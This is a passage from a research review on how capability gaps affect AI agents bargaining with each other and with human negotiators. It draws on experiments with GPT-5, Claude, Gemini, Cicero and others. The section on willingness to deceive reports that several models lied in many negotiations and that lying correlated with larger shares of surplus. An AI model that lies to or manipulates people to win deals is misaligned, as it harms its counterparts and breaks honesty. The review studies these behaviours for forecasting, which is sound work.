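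In one of their examples, a company trains a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) on data from people who object to its using certain personal details. If it uses them anyway, some of these people submit random data in protest. Suppose there are two categories, and the classifier is right 95% of the time with the personal details and 90% without them. If 30% of the data is random, accuracy with the details falls to 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 50% = 81.5%. The company would do better with the less capable classifier if using the details would make more than about 11% of the data random.

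Handina and Mazumdar proved that, in a class of smooth games with a single equilibrium, removing some of the learner's options can lead to a new equilibrium that the learner prefers, if some outcome other than the original equilibrium would be better for the learner and no worse for the other player. The result doesn't apply to zero-sum games, where any outcome that is better for one side is worse for the other. In a simulated game with 50 stages, the learner's payoff broadly rose as the researchers restricted its strategies, because the other player then moved the game on to stages where the learner's payoff was higher.

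The proof shows that a helpful restriction exists, but finding it may require knowing the other player's payoffs. The proof also doesn't imply that larger language models will do worse in practice. A more capable agent can usually copy a less capable one, and Handina and Mazumdar show that extra ability never hurts a learner that can set its strategy first and have the other side respond. Extra ability can hurt an agent when others have no reason to trust that it will leave that ability unused.

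### Where a much stronger agent could profit

A large capability gap helps the stronger player most in games that are too complicated for the weaker player to play well. Chess is zero-sum and has an equilibrium, but nobody can calculate it, so a much stronger player wins almost every game. In Shadarevian and colleagues' betting games, the gap between the best and worst language models was also wider in the hardest games. A stronger agent would probably have a greater advantage in negotiating a contract with dozens of linked clauses than in negotiating a single price.

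Repetition helps the stronger side if the opponent's habits last long enough for it to learn them. This could be a particular problem for AI agents, because a company may deploy thousands of copies of the same model. An opponent could learn the model's weaknesses in one negotiation and exploit them in the next thousand. It could also learn across copies, detecting a preference for rock by playing one round against each of 30 copies instead of 30 rounds against one. Updating the model would make some of that knowledge obsolete. A forecast of the weaker side's losses should therefore account for both the size of its errors and how consistent they are across copies and versions.

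A stronger agent can also gain by inferring its opponent's private information. A seller who can tell from a buyer's messages how much she is willing to pay can charge more, even if the buyer makes no arithmetic errors. Ordinary haggling involves this kind of inference, so in matches between stronger and weaker agents, skill should affect the shares of the surplus more than Rubinstein's formula suggests.

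## Bargaining between stronger and weaker AI agents

When language models negotiate with each other, the more capable one usually gets better terms. More capable models also tend to find deals that are worth more in total, so a weaker agent's share can shrink while the amount it receives grows. Forecasting how much a capability gap will hurt the weaker side requires estimating both effects.

### Larger gains and less equal shares

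In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested more than 30 models in over 5,000 negotiations. The agents divided up items, bargained over a treaty or decided how to spend a shared budget, with several turns of discussion. The researchers measured capability by a model's Elo rating on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). As capability rose, the agents together obtained more of the available value, and the stronger ones also extracted more from the weaker ones. Play changed from fair to exploitative within the range of current frontier models.

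Calling a split exploitative requires a standard of fairness. A Princeton senior thesis with the same title, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), scored each outcome on an exploitation index relative to a fair baseline. For items and treaties, the baseline was the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their outside options. If two agents divide $100 and neither has an outside option, an even split gives the largest product (50 × 50 = 2,500, against 2,400 for a 60–40 split). If one agent could get $20 elsewhere, its share under the solution rises to $60, so taking more than half isn't always exploitative. For the shared budget, the thesis used Lindahl cost sharing, in which each side's payment depends on how much it benefits. In a simple case, if a $90 project is worth $100 to one agent and $50 to the other, they would pay $60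 and $30.

A weaker agent can be better off with a smaller share if the total grows enough. Suppose two equal agents would split $100 evenly, and replacing one of them with a stronger agent raises the total to $120. The weaker agent gains if its share is above about 42%, which would give it the same $50 as before. With 45% it gets $54, but with 40% it gets $48. Zhang and colleagues conclude that choosing a more capable agent does not guarantee that everyone will be better off.

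The paper and the thesis seem to disagree about treaties. Zhang and colleagues report that outcomes were more stable across capability gaps in treaty bargaining than in the other two games. The thesis found the strongest signs of exploitation in item allocation and "diplomatic accords", which look like the treaty game under an earlier name. Both could be right if the paper's result describes how outcomes change with the gap and the thesis's result describes their average level. For example, a stronger agent might take 60% in the treaty game whether its lead is 100 or 300 rating points, but go from 51% to 57% in the budget game. The treaty game would then have more exploitation and also be more stable. The later experiments may also have produced different results. Item allocation looks risky for the weaker side in both studies, while in the budget game the thesis found that the main difficulty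 was coordinating when money was short.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) shows more clearly where the extra value comes from. Liang and Xu had models negotiate supply contracts between a seller who makes goods for $30 a unit and a buyer who resells them for $60. They negotiated an order quantity and a total payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high (80 units on average) or low (40). Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba played copies of themselves in 2,160 negotiations.

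| Model tier | Deals reached | Average rounds | Surplus obtained | Surplus after the cost of delay | Loss-making deals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagship | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |

The flagship models created the most value but took the longest. Under the prompts' rules, each extra round cut a side's payoff by 10% to 60%, which wiped out the flagships' advantage. Equilibrium players would have settled in 1.25 rounds on average and kept 96.4% of the surplus. The column without this discount is probably the better guide for most uses, since a round between two AI agents takes seconds. Liang and Xu treat the discounted figures as a stress test.

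The loss-making deals came mostly from the two models without reasoning training, GPT-4o-mini (36.2% of its negotiations) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%). Gemini 2.5 Flash, a baseline model that can reason, made them in 2.9% of its negotiations. The prompt told all of them to refuse such contracts. Buyers made the mistake more often than sellers, probably because a seller only has to check that the payment covers $30 a unit, while a buyer has to estimate average sales. A program that checks the profit before the agent signs would prevent most of these losses without requiring a better model.

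Flagship models already obtain 98.9% of the surplus in this game, so later generations can add almost nothing to the total. Any further improvement can only be in speed or in how the two sides split the money. Contracts with many linked terms leave more value to discover, so the gains for both sides could continue for longer.

### When only one side has the better agent

Liang and Xu also matched OpenAI's flagship GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini. The table gives the buyer's share of the surplus for each combination.

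| | GPT-5-mini sells | GPT-5.2 sells |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini buys | 41.9% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.2 buys | 52.3% | 37.9% |

When both sides start with GPT-5-mini, a buyer who alone upgrades to GPT-5.2 gains about 10 points, and a seller who does the same gains about 7. If both upgrade, the split moves by only 4 points, in the seller's favour. As the seller in the two mixed pairings, GPT-5.2 earned an average of $931 and GPT-5-mini earned $680. GPT-5.2 earned more partly because it held out longer, for an average of 2.46 rounds against 2.03.

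Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found a similar pattern with real goods. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to sell and buy. Agents then traded for them on the office's Slack channels, with no human involvement until people exchanged the items. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once and honoured the deals from one of them, 186 in total, worth just over $4,000. In two of the others, each person had an even chance of getting an agent based on the small Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model.

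For the same item, Opus sellers got on average $2.68 (13% of the $20.05 average price) more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 (12%) less than Haiku buyers. People with Opus also completed about two more deals. In one case, the same seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $38 through Haiku and $65 through Opus. If both sides switched from Haiku to Opus, the two average effects would nearly cancel, and the price would rise by 23 cents.

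The estimates have some uncertainty. As Anthropic points out, the agents chose whom to deal with, so part of the price difference may come from Opus finding better opportunities. That would still benefit the person Opus represented, but it would not be skill at haggling. Anthropic also reports an average price of $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. That larger difference compares different mixes of items, so the same-item estimates are a better basis for a forecast.

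People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one of the mixed markets and Opus in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them. The fairness ratings are reasonably good evidence that the gap was hard to see. The preferences are weaker evidence, because at least 20 of the 28 people would have had to agree for the result to be statistically significant. Participants may also have cared more about which items they ended up with than about a couple of dollars.

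If customers can't tell that their agent is losing, they have little reason to replace it, so a skill gap between two agents could last longer than a comparable one between human negotiators. But nobody has tested whether people would overlook a 13% loss on a car or a salary, where they have more reason to check.

### How the stronger agents get better terms

For the bicycle-style negotiations in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, the table counts a failed negotiation as zero and includes only cases in which some price suited both sides.

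| Model | Surplus obtained as buyer | Surplus obtained as seller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 46.3% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 66.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 33.1% | 45.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.0% | 54.7% |

Sellers did better partly because they named the first price. As a seller, o3 opened at an average of 3.04 times its reservation price, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. For an item with a reservation price of $60, o3 would ask about $182 and the others $118 to $128. o3 then came down quickly, giving up 55% of its remaining margin each round, and closed 95.6% of the possible deals. A high opening price leaves room to come down until the particular buyer accepts, so buyers who resist less pay more, which economists call price discrimination. In completed deals, o3 took 88.4% of the surplus when facing Gemini 2.5 Flash and 67.7% when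 facing a copy of itself.

As a buyer, o3 conceded the most slowly of the five, giving up 47% of its remaining surplus per round, compared with 67% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If a buyer can pay up to $100 and opens at $50, two concessions at o3's rate bring the offer to about $86, and two at Flash's rate bring it to about $95. Despite conceding faster than o3, Flash had the lowest deal rate of any buyer, at 86.4%. Its share of the surplus was smallest, at 17%, when the buyer's limit was in the lowest fifth, which left the least room for error. Flash got 30% when the limit was in the highest fifth, while o3 stayed between 44% and 50% throughout.

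But Bergemann and colleagues compared only five models, and o3 differs from the others in many ways besides its opening price. The prompts also advised all five models to open aggressively and concede gradually, so the tournament partly measured how well each model followed that advice. Making GPT-4.1 open at three times its reservation price would show how much of o3's success comes from its opening price.

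A forecast based on surplus shares would leave out some of the stronger agent's gains, because a surplus share is defined only when a mutually beneficial deal exists. When no price suited both sides and o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%, but copies of o3 never did.

In Project Deal, telling agents to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on whether items sold, on how much of the range between minimum and asking price the seller obtained, or on what buyers paid. In a follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices had agents trade books for them. Anthropic re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. By contrast, Liang and Xu cite a competition with 286 prompt writers and 182,812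 negotiations in which prompting strategy was a central driver of results. The findings may differ because a remark in a ten-minute interview that one wants to "negotiate hard" gives an agent much less to work with than a strategy designed to win a competition.

Project Swap also found a limit on how much better bargaining can help users. The agents traded well, and the markets fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about what people wanted. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of the books agreed with its user's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving an agent more information creates the risk that it may pass that information on to the other side. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) treats what each agent in a market should know as a design problem in its own right.

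### Training an agent to bargain

An agent can also improve by training on negotiation itself. Bergemann and colleagues first trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, to imitate transcripts of DeepSeek R1 negotiating with itself. The models then practised against GPT-4.1 using reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for the share of the surplus they obtained. The results below are from negotiations with GPT-4.1 in which a good deal was possible. The last column is the share multiplied by the deal rate.

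| Model and stage | Share of surplus in completed deals | Deal rate | Share of all available surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B buyer, untrained | 22.4% | 53.5% | 12% |
| 8B buyer, after imitation | 40.8% | 69.8% | 28% |
| 8B buyer, after reinforcement learning | 20.4% | 69.8% | 14% |
| 14B seller, untrained | 39.4% | 97.3% | 38% |
| 14B seller, after imitation | 51–68% | 49.3% | 25–34% |
| 14B seller, after reinforcement learning | 40.2% | 99.0% | 40% |

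Imitation taught the models to hold out for better terms. The 14B seller held out so much that it lost half of its possible deals and ended up with less overall. Reinforcement learning then taught it to close almost every deal, on about the same terms as before any training. In most of the combinations the researchers tested, each stage likewise moved surplus share and deal rate in opposite directions. The 8B buyer was an exception because it had negotiated so poorly at first that imitation improved both figures.

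Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which was zero both for walking away, even when that was the right decision, and for accepting a loss. Any profitable deal was therefore better than no deal, and a loss-making deal was no worse. When no good price existed, the 8B seller made bad deals in 0.5% of its negotiations with GPT-4.1 after imitation and in 4% after reinforcement learning. With o3-mini, which it hadn't faced in training, the figure reached 6.5%.

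This explanation fits the bad deals better than it fits the fall in the 8B buyer's share. On average, the part of the reward that depended on the outcome roughly matched the last column of the table, and it fell by half for that buyer. An agent that had fully learned to maximise the reward wouldn't have given up those gains. The reward also included marks for using the software correctly, and the training run may not have found a good strategy.

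The 8B buyer's gain from imitation alone may be the most useful result for forecasting. Its share of all available surplus more than doubled with no increase in model size, and much of the improvement carried over to o3-mini. A weaker agent can therefore narrow the gap in bargaining without catching up in general ability.

### Style, role and stated patience

General capability is also a poor guide to bargaining results when the models come from different companies. Liang and Xu paired the three flagship models with one another, with each model playing both buyer and seller. The table shows the buyer's share of the surplus in these pairings and when each model bargained against itself.

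| | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini 3 Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 sells | 37.9% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro sells | 43.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-Max sells | 66.4% | 79.0% | 91.4% |

Of the three models, Qwen3-Max got the best terms as a buyer from every seller and the worst terms as a seller from every buyer. Liang and Xu describe Gemini 3 Pro as the strongest model in matches between companies, partly because it averaged 66.7% as a buyer. However, that average includes its match with Qwen as the seller, an easy opponent that Qwen itself doesn't face in those matches. Gemini does best for a user who buys and sells equally often, though a company that only buys would have done better with Qwen. Averaged over both roles and all three opponents, Gemini gets 55% of the surplus, GPT-5.2 gets 49% and Qwen gets 46%.

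These differences look more like differences in disposition than in skill. A model that was better at bargaining should do well in both roles, as GPT-5.2 did against GPT-5-mini. Liang and Xu suggest that a model's provider can matter more than its capability. But their three flagships are close in capability, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a much stronger model from one company would bargain with a much weaker one from another. Zhang and colleagues' wider range of models is better suited to that question.

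Patience had a larger effect than either the provider or the model tier. The prompts told both agents how much each side lost from a round of delay. When the buyer was much less patient than the seller, equilibrium play would have given the buyer about 13% of the surplus, but buyers in the self-play tests got 40%. When the buyer was much more patient, equilibrium play would have given the buyer 91%, but buyers got 71%. More patient agents got more of the surplus, as the theory predicts, but the splits were much closer to even than they would be in equilibrium. If later models move closer to equilibrium, an impatient user could lose more than today, even if both sides' agents are equally able.

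Liang and Xu also point out that the person deploying an agent can choose how patiently it negotiates. Someone in a hurry could tell the agent to negotiate as if delay didn't matter. In the experiment both agents knew each other's patience, but a real opponent might suspect a bluff.

According to Liang and Xu, patience accounted for 90% of the explained variation in the split, and capability for 8%. However, the four factors they analyzed explained only about 15% of the total variation. The data also came from self-play, in which a model bargains with a copy of itself, so the 8% cannot measure the effect of a capability gap between agents.

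### Studies that find no advantage

A few studies have found little or no benefit from better models. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, conclude that negotiating ability does not improve with better models. They had four small OpenAI models negotiate the price of a house, with the seller willing to accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer willing to pay up to $235,000. People given the same task typically settled at $230,000. The median price was $225,000 for GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, $226,300 for o4-mini and $228,500 for GPT-4.1-nano.

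These prices show that the models bargained poorly as sellers, since a seller who accepts $225,000 gets none of the $10,000 surplus. Some sellers revealed their reservation price early, against instructions. Each model played only against itself, so the prices don't show which one bargains best.

Further tests gave one side a better outside option and less time pressure. When the models had background information about the house, o4-mini's median price was $226,300 with a strong seller and $235,000 with a weak one, although a stronger seller should get a higher price. This is good evidence that small models from 2024 and 2025 handled outside options badly. None of the four models was a frontier model even then, so the study doesn't show whether frontier models have the same problem.

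*SocialGym* (2026) matched different models against each other. GPT-5-mini came first in its negotiation games. The other nine models, which ranged from under 2 billion parameters up to GPT-4o, were within 27 Elo points of one another, and a 27-point lead gives an expected score of only 54%. In the two economic games, the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, came second, though its lead over most of the others could easily be chance. Below some level of ability, a larger model may therefore have almost no advantage in bargaining. This would be consistent with the clear differences that Zhang and colleagues and Bergemann and colleagues found among stronger models.

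The choice of game matters too. Mammadli and colleagues found only a weak link between model size and payoff, but none of their five games involved haggling over a price. When they had a language model choose which model should play, its choices did worse in most games than using almost any single model throughout. Even a user who can afford any agent may therefore find it hard to pick the right one.

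Extra reasoning compute is the only kind of capability that hasn't reliably given an advantage in bargaining so far. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of reasoning tokens and found no consistent gain. Liang and Xu found that higher reasoning effort made GPT-5.2 settle faster without changing the split, but both sides used the same setting, so the study couldn't have shown an advantage for one side. Both studies changed only the amount of reasoning, in models that had, or may have had, reasoning training already. Models with that training made far fewer loss-making deals than models without it, which suggests that the training matters more than the token budget.

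### Projecting the trend in exploitation

If stronger agents extract more from weaker ones, a forecast that extends this trend by a few generations depends heavily on what happens to the weaker agents. The table uses an invented rule in which the weaker agent's share of the surplus is 50%, minus 4 percentage points for every 100 rating points between the two agents. The total surplus starts at 100 and grows by 5 for every 100-point rise in the agents' average rating.

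| | Gap | Total surplus | Weaker agent's share | Weaker agent receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today | 100 | 100 | 46% | 46 |
| Both gain 200 points | 100 | 110 | 46% | 51 |
| Only the stronger gains 200 | 300 | 105 | 38% | 40 |
| Weaker gains 200, stronger gains 400 | 300 | 115 | 38% | 44 |

The weaker agent gains in one of these futures and loses in two, although the same rule applies in all of them. A chart of exploitation against the capability of the best models would omit the column that determines the outcome. Project Deal and the matches between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini suggest that most of the advantage of a stronger model disappears once the other side upgrades too.

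The rule may not hold. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports that when competition was intense, results no longer rose or fell steadily with capability, so a straight line would be wrong for the most adversarial negotiations. Developers can also raise a model's LMArena rating, which depends on people's votes, without improving its bargaining. In Pimpale and colleagues' backtests, forecasts that relied on this kind of rating had sizeable errors even though no task involved an opponent.

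In simple contracts, flagship models already reach nearly the maximum total surplus. Once the total stops growing, a smaller share leaves the weaker side with less. That side will still do no worse than its outside option if its agent reliably refuses any deal below it. The weakest models in these studies often accepted such deals, and a simple numerical check on each offer would help them more than another generation of general progress. The check would not stop a stronger agent from taking nearly all of the surplus above the weaker side's outside option.

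A direct test would keep one older model as a fixed opponent and have each new model from the same company negotiate with it in both roles. The surplus share and the deal rate together would show whether the advantage keeps growing, and how fast. Repeating the test with a second fixed opponent from another company would show how much of the result depends on the first opponent's habits. A forecaster would also need to know which agents people use, since the gap between the two agents in a typical negotiation may be much smaller than the gap between the best model and the worst.

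## AI agents against human negotiators

Human negotiators are a more stable baseline than other AI models because their skill doesn't rise with each model generation. Results against them so far are mixed. AI systems change people's minds more effectively than professional persuaders do, and GPT-5 beat business students at price haggling, but it gained no clear advantage over them in a more complicated job negotiation. An agent could gain an advantage over a person by reasoning more deeply, calculating more accurately, writing more and faster, or being willing to deceive. A forecast needs to separate these sources of advantage because they won't all grow as models improve.

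### Planning ahead

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Each turn they negotiate in private, then all move at once, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. In 2022, Meta's agent Cicero became the first AI to reach human level at the game. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that Cicero played 40 games in an online league against people who had not been told it was an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

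Cicero's language model was small, at 2.7 billion parameters, and mostly put into words the plans that a separate program had chosen. To predict what another player would do, the planning program assumed that the player was maximising

U = u − λD

Here u is the player's expected payoff, and D measures how far the player's choices depart from those of a model trained to imitate human games. A large λ yields predictions of typical human play, and lowering it moves them closer to optimal play. Cicero used a smaller λ for its own moves than for other players', so it expected its opponents to follow human habits more closely than it did itself.

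Predicting people in this way was essential. Bakhtin and colleagues had earlier trained an agent purely by self-play on a version of Diplomacy without messages. The method produced superhuman play in two-player games but poor play in games with several people, because the agent had never learned what human allies expect. An agent can therefore improve at playing copies of itself without improving at dealing with people.

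*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu et al., 2024) tested how much Cicero's conversation contributed to its success. In each of 24 games, two to four people played and copies of Cicero took the other seats. Cicero won 20 games. Its copies held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 if everyone had been equally skilled. Cicero also finished with more territory on average than the people who played the same country, for each of the seven countries, which is better evidence of its strength than the number of wins.

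When Cicero suggested a move, human players changed their plans to follow it 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% when another person made the suggestion. In games among copies of Cicero, replacing its messages with random ones from old games made almost no difference to the results. Cicero's advantage came from a planning program built specifically for Diplomacy.

There is much less evidence that general-purpose language models outthink people when bargaining. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), 78 students in Osaka divided 100 points, either with each other or with GPT-5.4, in a three-stage version of Rubinstein's bargaining game. Player 1 makes the first and third offers, and player 2 makes the second. Each rejection cuts the value of player 1's points by 40% and player 2's by 60%.

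Backward induction gives the equilibrium. In the last stage, player 1 can demand all 100 points. One stage earlier, those 100 points are worth 60 to player 1, so player 2 offers 60 and keeps 40. In the first stage, those 40 points are worth 16 to player 2, so player 1 offers 16 and keeps 84.

GPT-5.4 opened with an offer of 40 in 128 of 130 rounds in the main human–AI group. People made similar opening offers, averaging 38 to the AI and 42 to each other. About 86% of people accepted GPT-5.4's opening offer, so it earned roughly 52 points a round from immediate deals. That is about what people earned when they moved first against each other (51.4), but less than they earned when they moved first against GPT-5.4 (56.3).

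An opening offer of 40 could be sensible, since people often reject low offers. GPT-5.4's rejections are harder to defend. It turned down 20 human offers in that group, and each time its counteroffer would have left it with less than the offer it had refused, after accounting for the loss from delay. On average it asked to keep 42 points, which were worth only 17 by then. People often did the same, but economists usually explain that as a willingness to accept a loss to punish unfairness, which isn't an obvious goal for a software agent. Fu and colleagues ran the model at its default settings without asking for extra reasoning, which might have improved its results.

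Reasoning is the most likely of the possible advantages to grow with scale. But to benefit from better reasoning, a language model would also have to learn how the people it faces depart from equilibrium play, as Cicero did from 40,408 human games of Diplomacy with dialogue.

### Calculation and complicated deals

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui et al., 2026) is the most detailed comparison with trained negotiators. It reports 167 sessions with students at the end of negotiation courses at an American business school. Students negotiated with each other in 23 sessions and with GPT-5 in the other 144, by text and over up to six rounds of messages. The latest version uses a new method for ranking models and its claims are milder than the original's, but the human results haven't changed.

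In a negotiation over the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus and the students took 39.7%. In a job negotiation over several terms, the students took 53.8%, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). That analysis included only 40 sessions, so the true result could range from a small lead for GPT-5 to a fairly large one for the students.

GPT-5 did worse in the job negotiation than in the property negotiation, even though the job negotiation involved more calculation. This suggests that accurate calculation was not its main advantage, but the two tests also differed in other ways. Just before the job negotiation, the students had received coaching on deals with several terms. They also took either side of that negotiation at random, whereas in the property negotiation every student was a seller and GPT-5 was always the buyer. No students negotiated the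 property price with each other, so some of GPT-5's 60.3% may reflect an advantage that any buyer would have had.

Calculation may matter more for finding valuable deals than for claiming a larger share of them. Zhu and colleagues gave another job negotiation to the 23 pairs of students and to pairs of copies of each model. The table shows how much of the greatest possible surplus each obtained. The planning aids added two steps, one to track what the other side seemed to want and one to set goals and tactics each round.

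| Negotiators | Without planning aids | With planning aids |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students | 87.4% | – |
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| Grok 3 | 85.4% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 89.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

Without the aids, GPT-5 did significantly better than the students, and the bottom three models did significantly worse. With the aids, no model did significantly worse than the students. Weaker models benefited most. In matches between different models over deals with several terms, the aids raised ERNIE 4.5 from 12th to 7th of 13. GPT-5 benefited little, and its share of the surplus in the property negotiation was not significantly higher with the aids. Release order does not predict these results well, since GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both came out after GPT-5 and obtained less.

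The models' calculation accuracy improved abruptly. On the study's measure, it rose from 5.4% for GPT-4.1 to 99.6% for GPT-5, and from 15.3% for Grok 3 to 93.5% for Grok 4. GPT-5.2 scored 100%, so later models have almost no room to improve on deals of this size. They could still improve on larger contracts, but a person with a spreadsheet can also do that arithmetic.

A simple program can outperform a language model at bargaining. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player had private values for most of the colours, between 10 cents and $1 a chip, so a trade could leave both sides better off. They then ran the same games with groups of language models and with groups of copies of a purpose-built statistical program.

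In the three-colour version, people obtained 59% of the possible gains and the best language models 62%. The statistical program obtained 74% to 80% across the three versions of the game. After each reply to an offer, it ruled out every set of values that didn't fit the reply, then proposed whichever trade had the highest expected gain for itself. Other players often rejected its proposals, but it still gained the most.

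People and language models earned similar totals with different tactics. People proposed trades that looked fair, and others turned them down reasonably often. GPT-4o's proposals gave more to the other side, and other copies of it usually accepted them. An agent that concedes this readily might do badly against a person, but Qian and colleagues never mixed people and AI in one group, so the experiment can't show who would have won. It also used models from 2024. Two newer small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, couldn't reliably propose valid trades.

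### Speed and volume

The clearest experimental evidence for any of these advantages comes from persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, an AI or a human tried to change someone's opinion on a British policy question, and that person didn't know which they were talking to. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, and how much further AI moved it.

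| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching took another eight hours and used a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in the debaters' earlier conversations.

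AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points.

This test changed speed and length together, so it can't show which mattered more. Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of factual claims explains much of the advantage. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Coaching raised the debaters' count by 54%, or 1.6 claims, which implies that they still made fewer than five per conversation. The restricted AI made more than twice as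 many but was no more persuasive, so the number of claims can't be the whole explanation.

Persuading someone about policy is also easier than getting them to accept a worse price, because they lose nothing by changing their mind. In the fourth experiment, which did involve money, AI raised donations to a children's charity by about 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, while professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence. The sums were small, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced negotiators, whom they didn't test, might do better against AI.

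Fu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and Huang (2026) in which people acting as retailers negotiated with language models acting as suppliers. Most results resembled those of negotiations between two people. But the models got higher wholesale prices when the retailer bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers. Free discussion wasn't possible in that case, so the amount the models wrote can't explain their advantage.

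The opinion shifts mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. Losing the effect later would do little to protect a negotiator, because a contract usually still binds someone who regrets signing it.

Making AI agents faster probably won't add much within a single conversation. A person who reads 240 words a minute already needs more than a minute to read a typical AI reply, and can remove much of the speed advantage by asking for short messages or taking a day to answer. The remaining benefit is that one company can run thousands of negotiations at once and give each the attention that a human team would reserve for its largest accounts.

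### Willingness to deceive

Cicero did well without much deception. Its designers made its messages largely honest by tying them to the moves it planned to make. Wongkamjan and colleagues' software flagged a broken promise in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, compared with 1.5% of people's messages to each other. About half of the flags were false alarms, so the true rates are uncertain. The human players, who knew an AI was in the game, still suspected lies in Cicero's messages twice as often as in each other's.

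The main evidence that lying helps AI agents in negotiations comes from Zhu and colleagues' matches between AI models. An agent that lied when its opponent didn't took about 3.2 percentage points more of the surplus on average. This is only a correlation, since an aggressive agent may both lie more and ask for more. Other language models judged what counted as a lie, although the researchers checked these judgments against human ones. Instructing the same model to be honest in half of its negotiations would be a much more convincing test.

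Lying was often more common when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lied in 50% of price negotiations and 23% of those with several terms. For o4-mini, the rates were 47% and 6%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people haggling over a price rely more on claims that nobody can check, such as having a rival offer or an urgent deadline. GPT-5's best result against students was in a price negotiation, but the analysis of lying doesn't cover the human sessions, so it can't show whether deception contributed.

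In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, but a persuader that is willing to invent facts can always produce more claims.

How often a model deceives depends mostly on its disposition, so there is little reason to expect deception to increase steadily with scale. Grok 4 lied in about 11% of Zhu and colleagues' matches between models, its predecessor Grok 3 in about 16%, and Gemini 3 Pro in about 40%. The rate could rise if training for profit rewards lies that nobody catches, but developers can also train models not to lie.

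### How far the advantage can grow

A negotiator, however skilled, can't take more than the whole surplus and has limited room to create more value. Pairs of students who played the job negotiation already obtained 87.4% of the maximum value, so a perfect pair would have created only about 14% more.

The other side can also refuse. In the Osaka game, about 86% of people accepted GPT-5.4's opening offer, which let it keep 60 points. Asking for more would raise its expected score only if enough people still agreed. The table excludes anything the agent might earn in later stages.

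| Points the agent keeps | Acceptance rate needed to match GPT-5.4's result |
| --- | --- |
| 60 | 86% |
| 70 | 74% |
| 84 (equilibrium) | 62% |

An agent that always played the equilibrium would earn less than GPT-5.4 if more than 38% of people rejected an offer of 16 as insulting. A better negotiator would predict how much each person would accept. That skill could keep improving for some time, especially in negotiations where a person's messages reveal how badly they want a deal.

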